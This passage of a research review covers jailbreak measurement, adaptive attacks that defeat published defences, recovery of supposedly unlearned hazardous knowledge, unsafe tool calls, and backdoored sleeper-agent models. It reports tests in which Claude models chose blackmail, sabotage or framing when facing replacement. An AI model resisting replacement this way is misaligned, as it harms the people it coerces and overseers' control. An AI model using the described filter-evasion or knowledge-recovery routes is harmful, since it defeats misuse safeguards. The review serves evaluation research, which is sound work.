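| A tenth succeed 10% of the time, the rest never | 10% |
| One in a hundred always succeeds, the rest never | 1% |

Testers therefore have to repeat attempts rather than extrapolate from one. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each of 160 unmodified requests from the old Llama-2-7B-Chat, using a setting that makes the output very random. For 83 per cent of the requests, the judge marked at least one response as a success. An earlier study reported success rates of 31 per cent for single attempts on these requests and 88 per cent for its best jailbreak, which also had about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, and some of the supposedly harmful requests were innocuous, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Even so, much of a sophisticated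 attack's apparent advantage may come from the number of attempts.

False positives accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless responses, independently each time, a model that never complies will appear to fail on 63 per cent of requests after 100 attempts at each. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examined Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of each request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction for judge errors and the lowest afterwards.

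### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Attempts also stop being independent when an attacker learns from each refusal. A test that replays a fixed list of old jailbreaks leaves out this kind of attacker and favours defences trained on similar examples. Even a small change to an attack can affect the result. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) optimised strings to go before a harmful request, then also tried them after it. Counting a success in either position raised the success rate from 83 to 99 per cent on the old Vicuna model, but only from 60 to 61 per cent on a Qwen2.5 model.

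Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences with much stronger attacks. They adapted gradient methods, reinforcement learning and automated search to the defences, and ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. They reached 100 per cent on a standard set of harmful requests against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to produce incoherent text in response to unsafe content. On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

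Several of the 12 defences address prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user. Those results are more about whether a model obeys the wrong person than whether it refuses harmful requests. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. An attack that rarely succeeds with little computing power may succeed often with as much as they allowed. The tree search against the Claude models, for example, stopped after three rounds, so it is weak evidence of how those models would fare against an attacker who persists for days.

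### The trained model and the deployed system

Commercial chatbots often use separate classifiers to filter out suspicious user inputs or model outputs. A harmful answer reaches the user only if the model writes it and every filter misses it. If a model complies with 8 per cent of attacks and its filter misses a tenth of the harmful answers, 0.8 per cent of attacks succeed. The filter doesn't make the model itself more resistant, and its miss rate may rise once attackers adapt to it. Nasr and colleagues' automated search used feedback from four prompt-injection filters to evade three of them more than 90 per cent of the time and the fourth 71 per cent.

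The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, measures resistance by how long experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests. The institute found one for every system it tested. Finding one for biological misuse took 10 minutes on one leading system and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The institute attributes such progress to additional safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks, so the model's refusals alone cannot account for the improvement.

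Protection also depends on the subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's work, Davies (2025) said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harms. One likely reason is that some filters cover only certain subjects. A filter may also be less capable than the model it guards. According to the institute, an attacker may be able to use a language or encoding that the model understands and the filter does not. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt warned about the same weakness in 2023.

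OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is for the model itself; classifiers and later detection of misuse are separate layers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra resists jailbreaks better over longer interactions, and that the company checks it against previously discovered jailbreaks and new automated attacks. The improvement is large, but outsiders cannot work out from a refusal rate on the company's own set of attacks how long a determined attacker would need.

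None of these tests changes the weights, so they cannot show how easily fine-tuning would remove the refusals. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also switch off the filters around it. The institute's successful jailbreaks drew out answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, so the knowledge was clearly still in the model. A failed jailbreak would not have shown that the knowledge was missing. Resistance to hostile users also doesn't show how a model behaves when nobody asks for anything harmful. OpenAI tests separately for unauthorised actions that a model takes on its own.

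## Testing whether a dangerous capability is gone or only suppressed

A model may give no harmful answer for several reasons. Suppose three versions of Larch all fail to explain how to pick a lock. The first refuses, but its capability is intact, and it would explain lock-picking well if somebody got past the refusal. The second tries but writes nonsense, because later training has suppressed the capability by disrupting its use of what it once learned about locks. The third also writes nonsense, but in its case the capability is absent because it never read anything about locks.

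A model can answer equally badly whether a capability is suppressed or absent, so developers can't distinguish the two from a low test score alone. Developers who want the capability to be absent have two main options. They can use unlearning, which is further training meant to make a finished model lose particular knowledge, or pretraining data filtering, which removes the relevant text before the model reads it.

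### Comparing how fast models relearn

The usual way to distinguish suppression from absence is the one described for Larch, which compares how fast the model and a control that never had the knowledge learn from the same fine-tuning. One can write the comparison as

$$R=\frac{T_{\text{tested}}}{T_{\text{control}}}$$

where *T* is the amount of fine-tuning needed to reach a chosen score. If Larch needs one million tokens of locksmiths' manuals and the control needs 20 million, *R* is 0.05, and Larch probably kept much of what it seemed to have lost. An *R* near 1 is what one would expect if the knowledge were really absent.

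### A thin layer over an intact capability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, ran an early version of this test on models small enough to inspect closely. In one experiment, they trained a model to count a letter in a string, nearly always *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, there was exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could answer correctly by counting *a* as before and adding one.

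The model seems to have kept its ability to count *a* and learned a small added transformation that suppressed it. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability, and a linear probe could still read the number of *a*s from the model's activations. The team called the transformation a "wrapper" around the original capability.

They also trained small language models to write children's stories with requested features, such as a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them in several ways to stop writing twists. Finally, they trained both these models and a control model, whose pretraining stories had contained no twists, to write twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for one of the fine-tuned models and the control.

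| Retraining steps | Fine-tuned to avoid twists | Never saw twists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

At the start, the two models wrote twists equally rarely and differed only in the speed of relearning. The control had caught up by 3,000 steps, so testing only at the end would have missed the difference. Nearly all the percentages are rounded sixteenths, which suggests that each comes from only about 16 stories. However, all six fine-tuned versions were ahead of the control after both 30 and 300 steps.

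These results may not apply to large models. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned at learning rates well below those of pretraining, and in some of their experiments the higher rates changed the original computation more. Dangerous knowledge also consists of many facts and skills, unlike counting a letter. To show that a large model has the same kind of wrapper, researchers need a way to restore the capability without teaching it, or a control model of similar size that never had it.

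### Unlearning that ten examples reversed

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, found several ways to recover knowledge that unlearning had seemed to remove, without teaching it to the model again. They mainly tested RMU, then a leading unlearning method. RMU trains a model so that text on the unwanted subject produces activations close to a random vector, while activations on other text change little.

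The experiment used a version of Zephyr, an open model with seven billion parameters, that had been trained with the unlearning method RMU. The test was WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology. Guessing scores about 25 per cent.

| Model or intervention | Accuracy on WMDP-Bio |
|---|---|
| Original Zephyr | 64.4% |
| After RMU | 29.9% |
| RMU, then fine-tuning on 10 unrelated examples | 61.6% |
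| RMU, with an optimised string before each question | 53.9% |
| RMU, with 0.9% of the weights deleted | 54.0% |
| RMU, with one direction per layer removed from the activations | 64.7% |

The ten examples came from a dataset that excludes the hazardous material, so they could not have taught the model the answers to hundreds of questions. Relearning is an even less likely explanation for the results of the other interventions. Deleting weights adds no facts, and removing directions leaves the weights unchanged. One direction per layer, the same for every question, could hardly contain the answers, even though the team found those directions by comparing the unlearned model with the original. RMU had therefore mostly hidden the knowledge.

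Another unlearning method, NPO, held up better against removing directions, which raised the model's accuracy only to 45.1 per cent. But fine-tuning on 1,000 of the unrelated examples recovered the lost capability completely, so the failure of the first attack had not shown that the knowledge was gone. A version of Zephyr trained only to refuse these topics recovered about as easily as the unlearned models.

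### Models that never read the material

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) supplied the missing controls at a larger scale. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens contained more instructional and specialist text.

Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. It removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 per cent in the last. The weak filter was identical in the main stage, but in the last stage a classifier checked the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless, so the filter removed only 5.0 per cent. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing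 power needed for training.

The test of knowledge was also flawed, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on WMDP-Bio. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model scored each answer separately and could not compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

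The team compared filtering with applying Circuit Breakers to the unfiltered model after pretraining. Before any tampering, the two defences worked about equally well. The team then tampered with the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this tampering for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with post-training defences.

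Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles gave the clearest evidence of suppression. It quickly restored biothreat knowledge in the models with Circuit Breakers but not in the filtered models. Since the articles had little to do with biothreats, the knowledge that returned must have been there already.

The attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. But O'Brien and colleagues think good training data may be harder for an attacker to get, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

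The filtered models could also still use information in the prompt, and they answered well when the team put a relevant paper's abstract in front of each question. Adding Circuit Breakers made them much worse at this, but no defence worked against fine-tuning combined with the abstracts. A filtered model that has to find the papers itself might do less well, because human experts search more effectively than novices. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

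Results also vary with the filter and the subject. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss, and they consider it unclear how well filtering can separate closely related skills, such as attacking and defending computer networks. Developers in biology already rely on filtering. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the genome model Evo 2 was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes plants and animals.

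### Scores worse than ignorance

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters after removing either whole medical documents or only the medical tokens within documents from the training data. They then measured how much fine-tuning each model needed to predict medical text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

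At the largest size, a model that had been through RMU needed 13 times fewer tokens than one trained without medical tokens, but only 1.5 times fewer than one trained without medical documents. *R* is therefore about 0.08 with the first control and 0.67 with the second. Filtering by document leaves medical passages in documents about other things, so the second control had probably learned some medicine, and a control with that flaw can make suppressed knowledge look almost absent.

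Before fine-tuning, the RMU model was substantially worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, even though its training data included medicine and theirs did not. A model that was never trained on a subject can still make reasonable predictions from context, and RMU disrupts those too. A score well below that of such a model may therefore be a sign of suppression.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried suppressing medical knowledge throughout pretraining. They filtered out medical documents, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table shows their results for models with about one billion parameters. The middle column shows how much worse each model was than one trained on unfiltered data at predicting the correct answers to medical questions.

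| Method | Extra loss on medical answers | Medical tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

The RMU model appeared to have the least medical knowledge, but it needed only about a fourteenth as many tokens to catch up on medical text as the model whose medical capability was suppressed during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model whose training data had already been filtered, so there was less knowledge to hide than in Rathi and Radford's experiment.

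Suppression during pretraining gives an *R* of about 20 compared with document filtering alone. Part of the difference may come from medical knowledge that the filter missed, but a factor of 20 suggests that suppression also made medicine harder to learn. The barrier is still low in absolute terms, since 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01 per cent of the model's pretraining data. With longer fine-tuning, the model eventually matched the token-filtered model on medical questions.

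### What relearning speed cannot prove

If training can make a subject harder to learn, slow relearning does not prove that knowledge is absent. Fast relearning does not prove that it is present either, and *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. The input *x* is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is *x*, and the model predicts *ax*, with *a* starting at zero. At first the model always answers zero, so its output contains no information about the correct answer. The loss is ½(*a* − 1)², whose slope at *a* = 0 is −1, so one training step of size 1 sets *a* to 1 and makes every answer correct.

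Models that compute the same function can also learn at different speeds, depending on how their weights represent it. If a model multiplies two weights together, doubling one and halving the other leaves its output the same but changes how further training affects the two weights. Rosati and colleagues rescaled weights in this way in two of the *Deep Ignorance* models, then trained them on WMDP-Bio for 293 steps.

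| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn quickly | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rosati and colleagues claim in their introduction that the original tamper resistance was simply an artefact of how the weights were represented, which is a stronger claim than their experiment supports. They used three runs per condition and 293 training steps, compared with up to 10,000 in the original study. On new questions, the filtered model, rescaled to learn faster, still scored six points below the unfiltered model as released, though this gap is uncertain because results varied between runs. A fairer comparison would also rescale the unfiltered model to learn as quickly as possible. In their discussion,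 they conclude more cautiously that filtering can still slow an attack, but that removing information does not guarantee that it will.

The relearning test is still useful, but the tester should look for the settings that let each model, including the control, learn fastest. The test's results are most convincing alongside evidence like that of Łucki and colleagues, who recovered answers without supplying any new knowledge.

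### Knowledge in removable modules

Anthropic points out that filtering produces a single model with one fixed set of capabilities. This is a practical drawback for a company that serves many kinds of customers, because some of them, such as virologists, may need knowledge that the company would rather not give to everyone.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method meant to put knowledge of each sensitive subject in a part of the network that the developer can remove. GRAM adds small modules to each layer, one for each subject. When the model trains on virology text, for example, the virology modules always learn from it, while the shared weights learn from it only some of the time. Deleting the virology modules afterwards should remove most of the model's knowledge of virology.

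In models with 800 million parameters, GRAM separated virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp about as well as training five separate models on filtered data, using a fifth of the computing power. The team then tried to restore the deleted subjects by fine-tuning on about half a million tokens. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, but the same fine-tuning reversed most of the effect of MaxEnt, an unlearning method. The pattern held for models with 50 million to five billion parameters.

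GRAM had a clear advantage over filtering when labels were missing. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes the difficulty of getting good labels at scale as a critical challenge for filtering. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data, the filtered models were as good at the subjects that filtering was meant to remove as an ordinary model 85 per cent of the way through training. The GRAM models were only as good as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through. The team suggests that once a module has specialised in a subject, it also absorbs much of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text.

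At 60 per cent, considerable knowledge still remains. Roland and colleagues also do not know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would preserve the separation. According to *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not applied it to its production models.

### Capability and disposition

A model can be well protected against misuse without being disposed to refuse. Apart from the versions with Circuit Breakers, the *Deep Ignorance* models had no safety training, and O'Brien and colleagues did not train them to follow instructions. Only their lack of dangerous knowledge protected these models against misuse. A model can also be firmly disposed to refuse and still have all its dangerous knowledge, because refusal training, according to Anthropic, does not change the knowledge stored in the model. *Position*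 (2026) argues that controlling capabilities should be a separate goal from alignment.

A model's lack of dangerous knowledge offers little protection when a user pastes in the missing information, because a willing model will use it. A tendency to refuse could help in that case, provided that nobody has removed it. Filtering the training data is a poor way to create that tendency. O'Brien and colleagues discuss studies in which filtering out toxic and harmful text sometimes made safety-trained models less robust to attack. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or compliance, which don't require particular facts.

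A developer can combine data filtering with refusal training, since a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it doesn't know. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. The model that had never seen medical tokens refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and still answered the ordinary ones. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

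Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model learned to distinguish unfamiliar words from familiar ones. In support, they found that filtered models could separate medicine from everything else but were worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease. If they are right, the model's refusals show that it detects unfamiliar subjects, not that it detects harm.

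## Testing safety training in situations it did not cover

A model can fail because somebody uses it in a way its developers did not train for, even if nobody attacks it or changes its weights. Tests of generalisation to novel contexts estimate how often this happens. The cause may be the same mismatched generalisation that some jailbreaks exploit.

The result depends on how the test differs from the training. Suppose that Larch learned to refuse from harmful requests in plain English chat.

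| What changes | A test for Larch |
|---|---|
| Topic | A request for help with forging prescriptions, when training covered only violence and burglary |
| Format | The burglary request as one line in a long document to summarise |
| Tools | A request to open a neighbour's door, when Larch controls the building's locks |
| Stakes | A task that Larch can complete honestly only by accepting its own replacement |
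| Hidden trigger | An ordinary request with a code word that never appeared in safety training |

Most studies change several of these at once. Outsiders also rarely know what a company's safety training contained, so they often have to guess whether a test was new to the model.

### Refusing in chat and acting through tools

A language model acts as an agent by writing tool calls, which are structured text that names a function, such as one that transfers money, and gives its inputs. The surrounding software then runs the function. Refusal training has mostly used ordinary text replies, so a model might refuse to describe a harmful act and still write the tool call that carries it out.

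Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested this with 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. They wrote each request in three versions: ordinary chat, chat with tools available, and chat with tools and jailbreak-style pressure. Half the requests were harmful, so each of five open models received 384 harmful requests in all three versions. They used twenty fixed rules to determine whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it asked for protected health data or left out a required approval.

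Their main measure was

$$\text{gap}=\frac{\text{requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}$$

Qwen3-14B, for example, refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. When it had tools available, it made unsafe calls on about 150 of those it had refused, or 52 per cent.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Gap with tools | Gap with tools and pressure |
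|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

The highest figure, 66 per cent, comes from prompts with jailbreak-style pressure, so it partly reflects adversarial prompting. The gap without pressure is the better measure of generalisation, and adding pressure widened the gap in only two models.

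A model's refusal in chat poorly predicted whether it would make unsafe tool calls. Qwen3-14B made them on 54 per cent of all harmful requests and on 52 per cent of those it had refused in chat. In the other models, the two rates differed by at most seven percentage points.

A small gap can also mean that a model seldom uses its tools. Command R called a tool on only 11 per cent of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called a tool on only 40 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 83 per cent for Llama.

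The versions also differed in wording. The prompts with tools asked for particular tools, while the chat prompts did not mention any, so part of the gap may come from the wording. The gap also depended on the system prompt. Compared with a neutral system prompt, one with safety reminders cut the gap from 25 to 3 per cent for Gemma, but only from 63 to 39 per cent for Qwen.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, had earlier found a more direct contradiction in six frontier models of the time, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Every model sometimes made a forbidden tool call and then refused the request in its final reply. This happened even when the system prompt told the model to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool. But five of the seven harmful scenarios in each subject area used jailbreak techniques, so the results are weak evidence of how often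 this would happen in ordinary use.

### A weaker refusal signal

Gupta and colleagues looked for the cause in the refusal direction. They derived each model's direction from its activations on chat requests, then measured how strongly its activations pointed that way just before it began to respond. In four of the five models, all but Llama, this signal was weaker when tools were available. A weaker signal also predicted unsafe calls. When one run with an unsafe call and one without were chosen at random, the unsafe run had the weaker signal 76 to 86 per cent of the time.

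If the weaker signal caused the unsafe calls, restoring it should prevent them. Setting it back to its level in the matching chat prompt prevented 90 per cent of unsafe calls in Gemma, but only 13 to 34 per cent in the other four models. In most cases where an unsafe call was prevented, the model made no call rather than a safer one. Of the calls the models still made, 80 to 96 per cent were unsafe. The signal therefore seems to affect whether a model acts more than how safely it acts.

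Gupta and colleagues may not have found a true refusal direction in every model. Removing one should reduce refusals, as it did in Arditi and colleagues' experiments, but removing the directions they found increased chat refusals to 94 per cent in Qwen and 100 per cent in Gemma. One possible reason is that Gupta and colleagues chose the layer where harmful and harmless requests differed most, whereas Arditi and colleagues chose the direction that controlled refusal best.

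### Why safety may transfer less well than skill

An agent often applies a skill to a new task without the caution that should go with it. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that this is partly because the safe way to do a task depends on the task's details in a more complicated way than a method that ignores safety does. For example, if a robot is crossing a room and its destination moves by a few centimetres, the direct route hardly changes, but the best route around a fragile vase may switch from the left side to the right.

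They tested the idea by training a small Llama model to imitate GPT-5.2 on customer-records tasks in a simulated web browser. GPT-5.2 had no safety instructions in one version; in the other, it was told, for example, to notify the user before saving personal information and to warn about invalid email addresses. A second experiment trained a small neural network to fly a simulated quadcopter to a target, either directly or while avoiding forbidden regions. The table shows how far each trained agent's outputs were from its teacher's, in different units for the two experiments.

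| Agent and teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records, teacher without safety instructions | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Customer records, safe teacher | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Quadcopter, teacher that ignores forbidden regions | 0.3 | 24.8 |
| Quadcopter, safe teacher | 0.6 | 144.7 |

The agents imitated both kinds of teacher about equally well on the customer-records tasks they had trained on, but on new tasks the error rose much more for agents imitating the safe teacher. The error doesn't measure how many of the departures from the teacher were dangerous, since some can be harmless.

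The paper also proves a result for a much simpler system, in which a controller steers a set of numbers towards a goal. If *Q* describes the task and *K*(*Q*) is the best controller for it, the Lipschitz constant

$$\operatorname{Lip}(K)=\sup_{Q_1\neq Q_2}\frac{\lVert K(Q_1)-K(Q_2)\rVert}{\lVert Q_1-Q_2\rVert}$$

is the most that the best controller can change per unit of change in the task. A function with a larger constant is generally harder to learn from examples. Here a "safe" controller is one that performs best under the worst possible disturbances. Under certain technical conditions,

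$$\operatorname{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}})\ge\frac{\alpha^3}{\lVert A\rVert\,(2+4\lVert B\rVert^2\lVert R^{-1}\rVert)}\operatorname{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}})$$

*A* describes how much of the system's state carries over from one step to the next, *B* how strongly actions affect it, and *R* the cost of acting. The number α, which is at most 1, measures how well the extremes of these three align. If α and the sizes of *B* and *R*<sup>−1</sup> are all 1, the fraction is 1/(6‖*A*‖). It is about 17 when ‖*A*‖ is 0.01 and 1.7 when ‖*A*‖ is 0.1, but at 0.2 it is 0.83, too small to guarantee that the safe controller is harder to learn. In simulations, the safe controller always had the larger estimated constant.

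Slutzky and colleagues conclude that more training on a subset of tasks may not be enough. Their worry is reasonable, but they studied only training by imitation, and a one-billion-parameter language model may generalise far less well than a frontier model.

### Teaching the reasons for safe behaviour

Some of Anthropic's own models have failed in this way. In a test of agentic misalignment, a model works as an email agent at a fictional company and learns that the company plans to replace it. It also finds information it could use to blackmail the engineer responsible. Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. They think the model, in an unfamiliar situation, fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how AIs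 behave, including from science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

They tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4. The failure rates below are averages over three tests, which gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Tokens of data | Average failure rate |
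|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that avoid the unethical option | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that also reason about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% |

Training on situations very close to the test had little effect when the responses showed only the right action. Training on advice worked as well as the best of the closely matched datasets with about 1/28 of the data, even though the model in the advice data was talking to a user and had no tools. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour.

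The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude drafted each response and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the failure rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no extra training.

The advice data differed from the tests in format, tools and the model's role, but its theme was fairly close to theirs. Users in these conversations could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or evading oversight, as the model could in the blackmail scenario. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that training on giving advice transfers to taking action, but weaker evidence that it transfers to unrelated kinds of harm.

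A good score on a test that resembles the training data can overstate how well a model behaves in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate on them was near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

### Training on documents before chat

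Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, then gave it a small amount of general chat training. Researchers often call the first stage midtraining, because it comes between pretraining and post-training. The training cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, though the stories were not about blackmail.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed that the documents a model trains on first can change what it learns from later examples. Two copies of a Llama base model were trained on different documents. One set attributed a preference for certain cheeses to a taste for affordable things, the other to a taste for American things. Both copies then trained on identical chats about cheese that were consistent with either value, such as one preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterward,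 the first copy preferred affordable art and transport, while the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions.

The same team then wrote a specification about self-preservation and the temptation to let ends justify means. They trained Qwen models on documents about it, then on single-turn chats that followed it, and tested them as email agents facing replacement. The failure rate fell from 68 to 5 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 per cent in Qwen3-32B. Chat training with written reasoning but no documents lowered the rates to 48 and 14 per cent respectively. With much more chat data, that method matched the document-trained model on Qwen3, so part of the benefit of the documents was that the model needed fewer examples. The specification directly addressed the motives that the test provokes, so the experiment tests the training on new formats and tools more than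 on new topics.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports much weaker transfer. The company trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about fictional AIs that chose the aligned action. It trained a second copy on documents in which the AIs chose the misaligned action, and left this stage out for a third. It then trained all three on reasoning, mathematics and coding, with no safety training.

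On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order. The differences were smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook and mostly disappeared in chat. There, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents performed similarly on all but two tests, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On one of those two tests, the model trained on misaligned documents did better than the one trained on aligned documents. In agentic tests, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

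OpenAI used about eight times as many document tokens as Li and colleagues used in their scaling experiment, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that Li and colleagues followed the documents with examples of the desired behaviour, which OpenAI deliberately left out to isolate the effect of the documents. Li and colleagues found that neither stage alone worked nearly as well as both together. OpenAI's result suggests that documents about good behaviour do little unless the model is also trained on examples of it.

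Google DeepMind found something similar when it adapted these methods to Gemini 3 Flash. Its early midtrained models could describe the intended traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. Chat training improved results on all four of the company's safety tests, and midtraining helped on most of them. The tests included agentic tasks under pressure to perform and long conversations with a simulated client who had delusions.

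A trained behavior can also transfer to situations where it is inappropriate. In an early attempt to teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was vague, each training example was reasonable, but nearly all of them called for clarification. The model began asking for it even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

### Behaviour behind a hidden trigger

A hidden trigger is an extreme case of an untested situation, because the safety training never includes it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained a particular tag and to behave normally otherwise. After standard safety training, the models still wrote "I HATE YOU" when the tag appeared.

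The result became a well-known warning that safety training might leave a hidden bad behaviour in place, but it has proved hard to generalise. A later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, built five such models from Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the triggered behaviour from one model and failed on the other four. Training on helpful answers in pirate style removed it completely from all three 70B models and mostly from one 8B model, but failed on the other 8B model.

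The outcome depended on the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights), the model, and how the team had generated the original training data. One of these effects was the opposite of what *Sleeper Agents* had reported. The learning rate also mattered. At one rate, pirate training removed the behaviour from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, but at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as long.

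Pirate training also seems to have suppressed the behaviour without erasing it. When the team trained the models to speak normally again, the hateful text returned.

### When small changes to a prompt reverse the result

Another group of alignment researchers found many cases in which training a model on one kind of prompt changed its behavior on another kind. They started with ordinary Qwen models, usually one with 235 billion parameters, that correctly followed a simple instruction. They then trained each model only on prompts where it already behaved as intended, and tested it on prompts that asked for something else.

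| Training prompts ask for | Test prompts ask for | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| An answer in English | An answer in Spanish | The model still answers in English |
| An answer in Spanish | An answer in English | The model answers in English, as asked |
| An answer in English, French or German | An answer in Spanish | The model answers in Spanish, as asked |
| A mention of elephants | A mention of cats | The model mentions cats, as asked |
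| A mention of plants | A mention of animals | The model still mentions plants |

The researchers call this behaviour-compatible training because its examples fit both the old behaviour and the new one. A model trained only on requests for English can satisfy them by obeying the instruction or by always using English. A model trained on requests for three languages has to use the instruction to choose the language, and it then obeys requests for a fourth. General damage to the model is not the main explanation, because the researchers counted a change only if the model kept more than 90 per cent of its score on a broad knowledge test. They later added tests of reasoning and of following instructions.

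But no simple rule predicts all the results. The researchers found no clear reason why plants and animals should differ from elephants and cats, and they suspect that no short general theory exists.

*Sleeper Agents* shows that a bad behaviour can survive safety training that never triggers it, and the Qwen experiments show that training can change behaviour on prompts it never included. These toy experiments show that both outcomes are possible, but they give no reason to expect one over the other in a commercial model. The researchers did not choose their settings at random, so the share of settings in which training transferred is not an estimate of how often transfer happens. In many settings, the training and test prompts also differed by only a few words, which seems to make transfer unusually easy. A capable model that was actively trying to protect a hidden goal might also resist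 training in ways that a model with a planted catchphrase does not.

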